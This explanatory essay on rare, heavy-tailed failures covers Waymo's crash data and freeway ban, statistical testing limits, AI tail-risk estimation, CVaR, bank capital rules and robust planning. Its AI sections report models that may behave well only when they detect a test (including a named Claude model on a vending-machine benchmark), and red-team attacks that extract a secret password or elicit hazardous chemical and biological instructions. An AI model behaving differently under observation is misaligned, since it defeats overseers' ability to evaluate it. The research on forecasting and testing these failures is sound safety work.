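By June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer injury crashes, a difference of 841 over the full distance. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were down 95%, or 55 fewer. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) is a peer-reviewed version of the analysis that covers the first 56.7 million miles.

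Independent evidence supports the company. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The institute also warned that the current crash reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

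On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered the same construction closure on 5 November. Separately, another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV as saying it acted because the cars kept entering active construction zones with workers and equipment present.

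The ban and the crash figures are compatible, because the figures leave out most of what worried the DMV. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, since the company has too few freeway miles for a reliable comparison there. Driving into a work zone without hitting anything does not count as a crash. Waymo also has too few miles to judge deaths separately, although deaths matter most.

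The closure incident also raises doubts about independence, because the three Waymo cars may all have made the same mistake. Three human drivers who entered a closure would usually have made separate mistakes, although a badly marked closure could mislead people and software alike. After similar incidents in May, Waymo stopped its freeway rides and updated the software to handle closures better. Barmann (2026) reported in July, in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, that the cars were about to return. The update had not solved the problem, as Waymo cars were in a closed work zone again about three months later.

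Whether a good average is enough also depends on how fairly the benefits are shared. In Waymo's street data, pedestrians had 93% fewer injury crashes, a larger reduction than for people in general, but that doesn't make a road crew on a freeway any safer.

California's decision was therefore reasonable. It removed little of the measured benefit, because Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week on surface streets. Waymo chose to pause freeway rides in other states too. The ban may still do some harm if the cars are also safer than human drivers on freeways, but no published comparison settles whether they are.

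Banning the street service on the same evidence would have been much harder to defend. At the rates Waymo reports, having people drive instead would cause about 310 more injury crashes per 100 million miles. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation modelling study in which introducing slightly safer cars early prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo has an interest in that conclusion, and the result depends on the model's assumptions, but the basic point that waiting also leads to injuries is sound.

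Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that robotaxis should be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers if they are to expand. If that means at least ten times safer, Waymo's street service meets the standard for serious injuries, where it is about 19 times safer, but not for injuries of all kinds, where it is between five and six times safer. That standard might win public trust, but applying it to injuries of all kinds would have meant giving up the 841 avoided crashes.

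Reimer's other caution, that Waymo keeps changing its software, is more serious. The 82% figure combines many versions, and a new one could introduce a fault that none of the earlier versions had. On surface streets, Waymo's cars avoid about one serious crash every five million miles. By a rough calculation, a shared fault that caused 20 serious crashes at once would cancel this benefit only if it occurred about once every 100 million miles.

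### A test for relying on the average

An operator can usually rely on the average when losses are small, reversible, independent and frequently repeated.

A loss is small if the person who bears it can easily afford it, regardless of the operator's finances. It is reversible if somebody can undo it before it causes further harm. A company can cancel a slow query and run it again, but Knight could not simply take back four million trades. Losses are independent enough if no single update, data file or market movement can cause many of them at once.

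Repetition brings the actual result close to the expected one. If slow jobs occur independently, System B has a 9.5% chance of taking longer than System A over 100 jobs and practically no chance over 10,000. The repetitions have to come before the inputs change, so a million jobs over ten years may be less reassuring than 10,000 this week.

When losses are frequent and small, a badly measured average does less damage, because the error soon shows up in the bills and the operator can switch back cheaply. Such losses are also fairer, provided they do not keep falling on the same people. A customer whose daily query is always the slow one, for example, gets no benefit from the time that others save.

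A good average is enough for much ordinary software. In the discussion of *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, its author agrees with a critic that the big technology companies' products are full of bugs and still enormously valuable, because most of those bugs do little harm. For the same reason, a good average can be enough for a learned optimiser that plans nightly reports, though it might not be for one that handles payments.

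A system that fails the test may still be the best one available. Waymo's street service fails the test because injuries are often irreversible and its cars share software, but replacing it with human drivers would probably injure more people. Its average is a good reason to keep the cars on the streets, but the company needs separate evidence about rare, shared faults. For example, before the cars can return to freeways in California, Waymo has to show the DMV that it has fixed the problem with construction zones.

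## Can testing find a rare catastrophe before deployment?

Testing can put a probable upper limit on the rate of a rare failure, but only under the conditions tested. Lowering that limit tenfold takes about ten times as many trials. Other methods need less data because they assume something about the shape of the distribution's tail or the cause of the failures. If that assumption is wrong, the estimated failure rate can be far too low, or even zero.

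### The rule of three

A test of 500 jobs has a 61% chance of missing a failure like System B's slow job, which happens once in 1,000. More generally, if a failure has probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For small *p*, this is close to e^(−*pn*). A tester who wants 95% confidence needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

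e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *pn* ≈ 3 and *n* ≈ 3/*p*.

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, and one in a million takes about 3 million. At six seconds per job, 3 million jobs would keep one machine busy for 208 days, or 1,000 machines for five hours. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*. If an engineer then fixes the fault, the count should strictly start again, because the program has changed.

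Even a long test may not rule out many failures in a much larger deployment. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be almost one in 1,000, which would mean nearly 1,000 failures in a million jobs. To be 95% confident that the expected number of failures in deployment is below one, a company needs a test three times as large as the deployment.

The rule also assumes that test conditions match real use and that failures are independent. Suppose every job is slow on one day in 1,000 and none are slow on other days. The long-run rate is still one in 1,000, but a tester who runs 3,000 jobs on a single day has a 99.9% chance of missing the problem. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the tester would need to run jobs on about 3,000 days. If a defect like the one at NATS appeared once every 16 years on average, the same chance of seeing it would require about 48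 years of ordinary operation.

### Why most samples look too good

The rule of three limits how often failures happen, not how much they cost. Estimating the average cost is harder when the tail is heavy. Suppose each job has one of four possible costs:

| Cost | Chance per job | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | about 99% | about $1 |
| $100 | 1 in 100 | $1 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $1 |
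| $1 million | 1 in a million | $1 |

The true mean is about $4 per job. About 90% of 1,000-job tests contain no cost above $100 and average about $2, half the true mean. Most of the remaining tests contain one $10,000 cost and average about $12. About one test in 1,000 contains a million-dollar cost and averages more than $1,000. Statisticians call the estimate unbiased because its average over all possible tests equals the true mean, even though most tests underestimate it. With 10,000 jobs, about four tests in five are still too low.

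As samples from a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5 get larger, the share that underestimate the mean approaches two-thirds rather than half. The typical error shrinks, but slowly.

*Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (Huang, Lam and Liu, 2024) examines the use of past data to estimate the chance of a very large total loss. The data contain nothing beyond the largest loss so far, so an analyst who relies on them in effect cuts off the tail of the loss distribution at that point. This does little harm when the tail is thin, but when it is heavy, an extreme total usually depends on one enormous loss, so the cut can remove nearly all of the probability the analyst wants to measure.

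Bootstrap resampling, which Bao uses to vary its training data, does not solve this. In Huang, Lam and Liu's experiments with heavy tails, the bootstrap greatly understated the uncertainty, even when the sample was almost large enough to contain the rare event. However, estimates of how heavy the tail was identified the cases where this was likely, so an analyst can at least learn that more data is needed.

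### Extrapolating from the worst results

Extreme value theory uses the bad results in a test to estimate the chance of worse ones. It relies on a theorem that, for a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold *u* approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The chance of a loss above *x* is then

P(X > *x*) ≈ P(X > *u*) × (1 + ξ(*x* − *u*)/β)^(−1/ξ).

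The scale β measures how far losses typically go past the threshold, and the shape ξ measures how heavy the tail is. A positive ξ means a power-law tail, zero means an exponential one, and a negative ξ means losses have a maximum.

Suppose 100 jobs out of 10,000 take more than 60 seconds, and fitting those 100 gives β = 20 and ξ = 0.5. The estimated chance of a job longer than 1,000 seconds is then one in 60,000, although the test may have contained no job close to that long. But with 100 observations, the standard error of ξ is about 0.15, so the true value could easily be 0.3 or 0.7. With the same β, the estimate would be one in 850,000 at 0.3 and one in 15,000 at 0.7.

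Lam and Mottet (2015), in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, point out that there is no general rule for how high to set the threshold. If it is too low, the theorem may not apply, and if it is too high, too few observations remain.

One proposed method is more cautious than fitting a particular curve. It assumes only that the probability density is convex beyond some point, which means that the density falls ever more gradually and has no bumps. The method uses the more plentiful data near that point to estimate the density's height and slope there and the total probability beyond. It then finds the convex tail that fits these estimates and gives the largest possible risk.

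Lam and Mottet compared the two methods on 100 artificial samples of 200 observations each. They knew the true distribution, so they could check how often each method's 95% confidence limits covered the true value.

| Range of outcomes | True chance, per million | Fitted Pareto: average upper limit | Limits held | Worst-case bound: average upper limit | Limit held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 2,140 | 3,870 | 62% | 10,300 | 94% |
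| 6 to 7 | 120 | 548 | 51% | 4,330 | 100% |
| 9 to 10 | 3.5 | 103 | 37% | 2,310 | 100% |

The fitted curve was closer on average, but its limits failed much more often than the stated 5%. The worst-case bound was reliable but became almost useless far from the data, where it was about 660 times the true chance. Lam and Mottet recommend the fitted curve to people who need only a rough order of magnitude and the worst-case bound to those who need a dependable limit.

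Neither method would work for System B, whose jobs all take either 6 or 1,000 seconds, because the fast jobs contain no evidence of the slow ones. Extrapolation suits losses that grow gradually, such as fire damage, but it is a poor guide to failures that have a separate cause.

An operator choosing between systems may only need to know which has the worse tail. Ahn and Kim (2025), in *Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation*, prove that for heavy-tailed losses, the system whose tail thins out fastest is the safest at sufficiently extreme levels. Comparing these rates is then more reliable than estimating each system's rare losses directly. But those levels may be more extreme than the operator cares about. If one system's chance of a loss above *x* dollars is 0.001/*x* and another's is 1/*x*², the second system's tail thins out faster, but it is safer only for losses above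 $1,000.

### Making failures more common

Importance sampling tests rare conditions more often than they occur in real use, then weights the results to correct for this. If P(*x*) is the probability of input *x* in real use and Q(*x*) is its probability in the test, a failure on *x* has weight P(*x*)/Q(*x*).

Suppose a service fails only when the network is slow while a backup is running, and each condition occurs independently in one trial in 1,000. The failure rate is one in a million. If a tester creates each condition independently in half of the trials, about a quarter of the trials fail, and each failure has a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or four in a million. The estimate is then about 0.25 × 4 in a million, which matches the true rate of one in a million. With 1,000 trials, its standard error would be about 5% of the failure rate. Ordinary testing would need more than 300 million trials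 to be as precise.

The tester must know which conditions to make common and how often they occur in real use. If the service also fails on 29 February and nobody simulates that date, the estimate leaves those failures out, with no sign that they are missing. Some failures are also too dangerous to cause on purpose. A crypto exchange, for example, cannot set off a real crash to test its liquidation rules.

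Testers can search for inputs that cause failures without knowing how likely those inputs are in real use. Software companies often employ a "red team" to make their products fail. Each failure the team finds gives engineers something to fix, but a search that finds none does not show how often users will encounter failures. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI safety, gives three reasons why such a search can miss catastrophic behaviour in an AI system. Users may try inputs that the red team did not consider, attackers may have more resources than the red team, and the system may behave well because it detects signs of a test.

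The rule of three does apply to the search itself. If 3,000 independent attempts all fail, each attempt's chance of success is probably below one in 1,000, but only for people who attack the same way the testers did.

### Estimating tail risk inside a neural network

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (Alignment Research Center, 2024) sets out a programme for estimating the chance of catastrophic behaviour by studying a network's internal calculations, without finding an input that causes the behaviour. Suppose a network behaves catastrophically only if 20 internal signals are all strong at once, and each is strong on one input in 100. If the signals are independent, the chance is (1/100)^20, or 10^(−40), which is too small to measure by testing. But if a common cause makes all 20 strong together, the chance could be as high as one in 100, so the estimate depends almost entirely on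 how the method accounts for links between the signals.

One version of the method models the inputs as a bell curve, then approximates the distribution of each layer of the network in turn, through to the output. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged at the time that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling.

Two of its researchers, Wu and Hilton (2024), created a way to measure progress in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The task is to estimate how often a particular token (a word or part of a word) will be a small language model's top prediction for the next token, when the chance is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Even with that many inputs, a one-in-a-billion token would be the top prediction only about four times.

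Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used these rates to test a method called splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. A one-in-a-billion event, for example, might become nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. At each step, the program keeps the cases closest to the event, copies them, varies the copies slightly, and measures how many get closer still. Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to the network's internal signals instead of its text inputs.

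For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token and estimated a probability of zero, a dangerous error because it looks the same as safety. An older method that recombines internal signals avoided zeros but tended to estimate too high. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token, and it sometimes seriously underestimated the probability. The best method depends on whether a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. The largest model tested had only four layers. Splitting also needs a measure of how close a case is to failure, so it can't help with a fault that produces no near misses.

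The programme has had a clear success with untrained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a 2026 paper on simple networks with random weights. The paper's method estimates a network's average output without running the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. Sampling *N* inputs gives almost no information about events much rarer than 1/*N*, but with similar computation the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/*N* to within 30%.

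Training breaks the approximations that make this possible. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* says that merely matching random sampling on a trained network with 432 parameters would be "a major research breakthrough". Large language models have billions of parameters, so the method is far from being able to certify one.

### Forecasting rare AI failures from smaller tests

A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request every time in a test and still have a small chance of complying. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small chances to forecast behaviour at a larger scale. They measure the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, take the ten highest probabilities, and extrapolate from them using extreme value theory.

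Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one in 100 million chance (10^(−8)) of producing dangerous instructions, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance (10^(−4)). The method assumes that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here one half. The riskiest query in 10,000 would then have a 1% chance (10^(−2)), and the riskiest in 100,000 about a 10% chance (10^(−1)). A developer could therefore foresee such failures without having observed any.

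Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside that range were often far outside it. About a third of the forecasts were too low, whereas a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues' method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution.

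*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that forecasts can fail even then. If a dangerous kind of query is common enough to appear in deployment but too rare to appear in the test, the forecast describes only the other queries. Some error is also random, and some arises because the tails do not follow the assumed straight line. On real user messages marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest chance of a reply beginning with an offensive word for all 11 language models tested.

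One proposed remedy is to change the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. During training, a program repeatedly splits a large set of tasks into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, uses the test set to forecast the highest risks in the deployment set, and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast error. A safeguard blocks changes that would directly raise a task's risk. In a run without this safeguard and with a fixed split of the tasks, the forecasts improved, but the highest chance of failure rose from 11% to more than 50%.

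In the main experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. Only 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On new passwords, the new training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and ordinary safety training cut it by a factor of less than six, though both kinds of training made the worst leaks far less likely. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid and avoid traps. The new training cut the error by a factor of 14 and ordinary training by 15, but after a further statistical correction the factors were 52 and 26.

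The gains were smaller on the toxic messages. A version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of messages. Earlier attempts on these messages had ruined the models' replies.

Schwarzer and Niekum also checked whether the models had learned to leak the password later in a reply, where the training did not measure it. One model leaked it in 388 of 8,064 sampled replies before training and in none afterwards. If the replies are independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in 2,700 for the remaining leak rate on those prompts. The training included many optimised attacks, so the experiment does not show that a forecast would hold for a kind of attack that nobody thought to include.

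### Which failures a test can bound

Testing works well for a frequent, repeatable task in stable conditions. A company can run millions of database queries and reliably estimate the maximum rate of slow ones, as long as the data and workload stay similar. It can also test a known condition directly, however rare that condition is. One oversized feature file would have crashed Cloudflare's software in any test, so the engineers did not need to wait for the database to produce one by chance. A test that delayed one of AWS's Enactors might also have exposed the fault in AWS's system.

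Testing cannot rule out failures that occur only under conditions the tests omit. Knight Capital's disaster required a server without the new code, so tests on correctly updated servers could not have revealed it, however many were run. Likewise, Zillow could not use sales from a rising market to test how its model would perform in a cooling one. Some conditions arise only from using the system at full scale, as happened in the crypto crash of October 2025.

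Tests of an AI system may not show how it behaves when it isn't being tested, as with Claude Fable 5.2 on the vending-machine benchmark. If a model acts differently when it recognises a test, a million more trials of the same kind give a more precise estimate of how it behaves under test, but not of how it behaves in use.

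## Which guarantees cover the tail, and what do they cost?

Tail guarantees limit how often extreme losses happen, how large they are on average, or how large any one of them can be. Stronger guarantees usually reduce average performance more, and every guarantee depends on assumptions about the inputs, the costs or the conditions that can occur.

The table applies the main measures to System A, which takes 10 seconds on every job, and System B, which takes 6 seconds on 999 of every 1,000 jobs and 1,000 seconds on the other one.

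| Measure of running time, in seconds | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 7.0 |
| 99th percentile (p99) | 10 | 6 |
| 99.9th percentile | 10 | 6 |
| Average of the worst 1% (99% CVaR) | 10 | 105.4 |
| Average of the worst 0.1% (99.9% CVaR) | 10 | 1,000 |
| Worst case | 10 | 1,000 |

B beats A on the mean and both percentiles, and does far worse on everything else.

### High-probability bounds

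A high-probability bound has the form

P(loss ≤ *x*) ≥ 1 − δ.

System B satisfies this with *x* = 6 seconds and δ = 0.001. The bound limits how often a larger loss can happen, but not how large it can be.

The chance of a breach also adds up over many jobs. A company that runs 1,000 jobs and wants a 99% chance of keeping them all within a limit needs δ to be about 0.00001 for each job. The lowest limit that B can meet at that δ is 1,000 seconds.

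How much the limit must rise to give more confidence depends on the tail. If losses follow an exponential distribution, cutting δ from 1% to one in a million triples the limit. If they follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5, the limit becomes about 460 times as high. A designer can instead keep the limit and make breaches rarer by making the system more cautious. For example, Fan and Glynn's bandit algorithms get a lighter tail only by exploring more, which raises expected regret.

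### Percentile targets

A percentile target fixes the probability and asks how low the limit can be. Financial firms call this limit the value at risk, or VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, define it for a loss X and a probability β as

VaR = the smallest *a* for which P(X ≤ *a*) ≥ β.

The 99% VaR is therefore the same number as p99, and it also ignores how large the losses beyond it are. A rule that p99 must stay below 10 seconds accepts System B but rejects a system that takes 5 seconds on 98% of jobs and 11 seconds on the rest, even though that system has a lower mean than B and never takes longer than 11 seconds. A percentile target can therefore worsen average performance without preventing the worst losses.

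Another problem with percentiles is that an engineer can't add up the limits for each part of a system to get a limit for the whole. Rockafellar and Uryasev point out that the VaR of two portfolios together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. In System B, one job has a 99.9th percentile of 6 seconds, but two independent jobs in a row have a 99.9th percentile of 1,006 seconds, rather than at most 12, because the chance that at least one of them is slow is almost 0.2%.

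### Conditional value at risk

CVaR averages the losses in the worst share of cases, so it reflects their size as well as their frequency. The usual description, the average of all losses at or above the percentile, fails for System B. Every job takes at least 6 seconds, so that average covers all the jobs and comes to 7.0. Rockafellar and Uryasev avoided this problem in their first paper by assuming that the distribution has no jumps. Their formula also works without that assumption, as Christianson, Sun and colleagues (2024) set out in *Risk-Sensitive Online Algorithms*:

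CVaR = the minimum over *a* of { *a* + E[max(X − *a*, 0)] / (1 − β) }.

The expression adds a threshold *a* to the average excess above it, scaled up by the size of the tail. For System B with a threshold of 6, the excess is 994 seconds with a probability of 0.001, or 0.994 on average. The 99% CVaR is then

6 + 0.994 / 0.01 = 105.4 seconds.

Other thresholds give higher values, such as 204.4 for a threshold of 5 and 190 for a threshold of 100. Averaging the worst 1% of jobs directly gives the same answer. A tenth of them take 1,000 seconds and the rest take 6, so the average is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 6 = 105.4 seconds. At 99.9%, every threshold from 6 to 1,000 gives the same minimum, 1,000 seconds. The lowest of these thresholds, 6 seconds, is the VaR, so one calculation produces both measures.

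The formula made CVaR practical to optimise. A program can search for the best decision and threshold together, without first working out the percentile. If losses are a convex function of the decision, any minimum the search finds is the true one. With a sample of possible outcomes, the problem often becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Rockafellar and Uryasev applied the formula to a portfolio of large-company shares, small-company shares and government bonds. They also proved that if losses follow a bell curve and the investor's minimum required return constrains the choice, minimising VaR, CVaR or variance leads to the same portfolio. The choice of measure matters when losses don't follow a bell curve, as with heavy-tailed losses.

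A limit on CVaR is much stronger than a limit on the mean. Markov's inequality applied to B's mean shows only that at most 0.7% of jobs can last 1,000 seconds or more. The same reasoning applied to the 99% CVaR lowers the bound to 0.105%, and the true share is 0.1%.

But CVaR is still an average, so it can hide an extreme loss if the loss is rare enough. If the slow job happened once in a million instead of once in 1,000, it could last 11.5 days and the 99% CVaR would still be 105.4 seconds.

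Meeting a CVaR limit can raise the mean. If a company can send each job at random to A or B and wants a 99% CVaR of at most 50 seconds, it can send only about 40% of its jobs to B. This raises the mean to 8.8 seconds, from 7.0 with B alone. The comparison also depends on the share of worst cases that the company chooses to average, since B has a lower CVaR than A only if that share is more than about 25%.

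### Why bank regulators changed their measure

Banks must hold enough capital to absorb losses on the shares, bonds and other instruments they trade. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, used to base this requirement mainly on value at risk (VaR). Some banks suffered major trading losses in the 2008 financial crisis. The Basel Committee's *The market risk framework* (2019) lists inadequate measurement of tail risk among the faults of the old rules. A bank could meet a VaR limit while holding positions that would lose very large sums on the worst 1% of days.

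The Basel Committee raised capital requirements as a stopgap in 2009 and began a full review in 2012. In January 2016 it replaced VaR with expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, to ensure "prudent capture of 'tail risk'" (Basel Committee, 2016). It also accounted for instruments that become hard to sell in a crisis. Banks were to start using the new rules in 2019, but the committee postponed this to 2022 and revised the rules again in the meantime.

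According to AnalystPrep's *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB)*, the confidence level also changed, from 99% for VaR to 97.5% for expected shortfall. For losses that follow a bell curve, the two measures are nearly equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. For Pareto losses with an exponent of 1.5, expected shortfall is about 63% higher than VaR. The switch therefore matters mainly for banks whose losses have a heavy tail.

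The Basel Committee estimated that the revised rules would raise capital requirements for market risk by 22% on average, compared with the rules in force after 2009. This estimate covers all the revisions together, not the effect of expected shortfall alone.

One objection to expected shortfall is that it is hard to estimate. A year has about 250 trading days, so the worst 2.5% is about six days, and one extreme day can dominate their average. A bank can use extreme value theory to extrapolate from less extreme days, but the estimate then depends on the fitted tail. Even for System B, which has only two possible running times, a tester would need nearly 400,000 jobs to estimate the chance of a slow job to within 10% of its true value with 95% confidence.

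Another objection to expected shortfall is that it is harder to back-test than VaR. A bank or regulator back-tests a model by comparing its forecasts with what happened later. For a 99% VaR, they count the days when losses exceeded it. They should find two or three a year, so ten would suggest a bad model. To test expected shortfall, they must also judge whether the losses on those few days were about as large as forecast.

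In 2011 the statistician Tilmann Gneiting proved that no scoring rule for expected shortfall alone reliably gives the correct forecast the best average score, though such rules exist for VaR. Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel later showed that a rule can score the two measures together, so regulators can still compare models.

Neither objection is a good reason to go back to VaR alone. VaR is easier to estimate and test partly because it does not depend on the size of the largest losses.

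### Robust optimisation

Probability, percentile and CVaR limits all assume that the distribution of losses is known. Robust optimisation allows for a set U of possible distributions and chooses the decision that does best under the worst of them:

minimise, over decisions, the maximum over Q in U of the expected loss under Q.

CVaR is a special case. Christianson and colleagues give an equivalent definition in which an adversary may change the probabilities within a limit. For the 99% CVaR, the adversary can make any outcome up to 100 times as likely. Slow jobs under System B could then rise from one in 1,000 to one in ten, which would raise the mean to 105.4 seconds. A company that limits its 99% CVaR therefore also limits its expected loss under any such change.

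B loses its advantage once slow jobs become slightly more than four times as common, so a company that allows for a larger increase should choose A. With A, it loses about three seconds per job if the increase never happens. Researchers call this loss the price of robustness.

Changing the probabilities of known outcomes does not cover new ones, so some robust methods use no probabilities. The planner lists the conditions that could occur and looks for the plan with the best worst-case result across them. This protects against even very rare conditions, but only if they are on the list.

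### Planning for a typhoon

Kilb, Bienstock and Newman (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization*, plan relief for Typhoon Noru, which hit the Philippines in September 2022. They use probabilities to decide when to send supplies and a robust method to choose delivery routes.

Weather services publish probabilities for a storm's path, and these forecasts improve as the storm approaches. Between 49 hours and one hour before landfall, the predicted landing place moved about 70 miles and the width of the forecast zone halved to about 110 miles. Waiting therefore helps planners put supplies in the right places, but water from the United States takes 24 hours to arrive. Kilb and colleagues compared five dispatch times.

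| Hours before landfall | Time to complete deliveries, plus any lateness (hours) | Expected unmet demand | Combined score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 106 | 29% | 135 |
| 37 | 98 | 28% | 127 |
| 25 | 75 | 20% | 96 |
| 13 | 82 | 15% | 97 |
| 1 | 89 | 9% | 98 |

The best time in the model is 25 hours before landfall, by a narrow margin. In the score, one hour of delay equals one percentage point of unmet demand. If unmet demand counted about 30% more, the best time would be one hour before landfall. Kilb and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot determine this weighting and that the people responsible have to choose it.

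Damage to particular roads is much harder to forecast because it depends on local rainfall, drainage, debris and maintenance. For the final deliveries, the researchers therefore alternated between two programs. One plans the fastest routes. The other finds the roads that carry the most trucks and adds a penalty for using them, as if an enemy had attacked them. The first program then plans again. After three rounds, the busiest road carried 22 trucks instead of 31, and traffic on the central corridor out of Manila fell from 109 trucks to 38. Most of the diverted trucks moved to separate routes to the east and west.

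The robust plan delivered supplies more slowly at first, but both plans completed about 90% of deliveries within 350 to 400 minutes. Robustness added little delay because the area had other usable roads. The delay would be much greater where the only alternative is a long detour.

Each method addressed a different decision, so the results do not show which method is better. They show how widely the robust plan spreads the trucks, but not how many supplies would arrive after a road failed. Spreading the trucks probably helps if one corridor closes, but it might do little if the storm floods all three. Kilb and colleagues recommend probabilistic planning when the planner trusts the probabilities and can accept varied outcomes, and robust planning when the tail is catastrophic or nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.

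### Worst-case bounds and the rent-or-buy problem

A worst-case bound holds for every input that the model allows. Computer scientists often state it as a competitive ratio, which compares an algorithm's cost with the lowest cost possible for someone who knew the future:

cost of the algorithm ≤ *c* × lowest possible cost, for every input.

The standard example is the rent-or-buy problem, often called the ski rental problem. Suppose a company can rent a machine for $1 a day or buy it for $100, and does not know how long it will need the machine. If it always rents, it could pay thousands of dollars, and if it buys at once, it could pay $100 for a single day's use.

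The break-even rule is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. If the company needs the machine for fewer than 100 days, it pays the lowest possible amount. If it needs the machine for 100 days or more, it pays $199, when buying at once would have cost $100. The rule therefore never costs more than twice the minimum, and no fixed rule can guarantee a ratio lower than about 2.

This protection is expensive when long use is common. A company that always needs the machine for a year pays $199 each time under the break-even rule, but would pay $100 if it bought at once. *Learning-augmented Online Algorithm for Two-level Ski-rental Problem* (2024) observes that algorithms with worst-case guarantees are often too conservative to do well on average.

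Choosing the purchase day at random lowers the ratio from 2 to about 1.58, because no single length of use is the worst for every purchase day. But this bound covers only the expected cost over the algorithm's random choices, so it is partly an average-case guarantee. Christianson and colleagues replaced the expected cost with its CVaR, the average cost over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, and found that randomness helps less. When the company pays in whole days and that share is small enough, the plain break-even rule is the best possible.

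### Using a forecast while capping the damage

A machine-learning model can often forecast how long the company will need the machine. The naive approach is to buy at once if the forecast is at least 100 days, and otherwise rent for as long as necessary. This always costs the minimum if the forecast is perfect. But if the forecast is 50 days and the company needs the machine for 10,000 days, it pays $10,000 instead of $100.

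Algorithms with predictions use such a forecast but limit the damage when it is wrong. Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, add a setting λ between 0 and 1 that controls how far the algorithm trusts the forecast. If *b* is the purchase price in days of rent, the rule is:

- if the forecast is at least *b* days, buy at the start of day λ*b*;
- otherwise, buy at the start of day *b*/λ if the need continues that long.

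Both days are rounded up. The rule guarantees a ratio of at most 1 + λ when the forecast is exactly right (its consistency) and at most 1 + 1/λ whatever the forecast (its robustness).

Suppose *b* is 100 and λ is 0.5. If the forecast is for long use, the company buys on day 50 and pays $149 in total, which is at most 1.49 times the minimum if the forecast is right. In the worst case, the need ends on day 50, and the company has paid 2.98 times the $50 that renting would have cost. If the forecast is for short use, the company waits until day 200 to buy. If the need lasts that long, it pays $299, which is 2.99 times the $100 it would have paid by buying at the start.

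| λ | Highest ratio if the forecast is right | Highest ratio if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |

With λ at 1, the algorithm ignores the forecast and follows the break-even rule. Lower values of λ improve the result when the forecast is right but weaken the guarantee when it is wrong. The guarantee requires no assumption about the forecaster's accuracy, which is useful when inputs may change after training.

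Two forecasting errors can have similar cost ratios but very different losses in dollars. With λ at 0.1, a wrong forecast of long use can make the company pay $109 instead of $10, and a wrong forecast of short use can make it pay $1,099 instead of $100. Both ratios are about 11, but the company loses $99 in the first case and $999 in the second.

The long wait after a forecast of short use saves nothing if the forecast is right, because the company would also only rent under the break-even rule. The wait helps when the forecast is slightly too low. If the forecast is 99 days and the true need is 101, the company pays $101 instead of the $199 it would pay under the break-even rule. A company that fears large errors more than small ones could buy on day 100 after a forecast of short use and keep the low λ for forecasts of long use.

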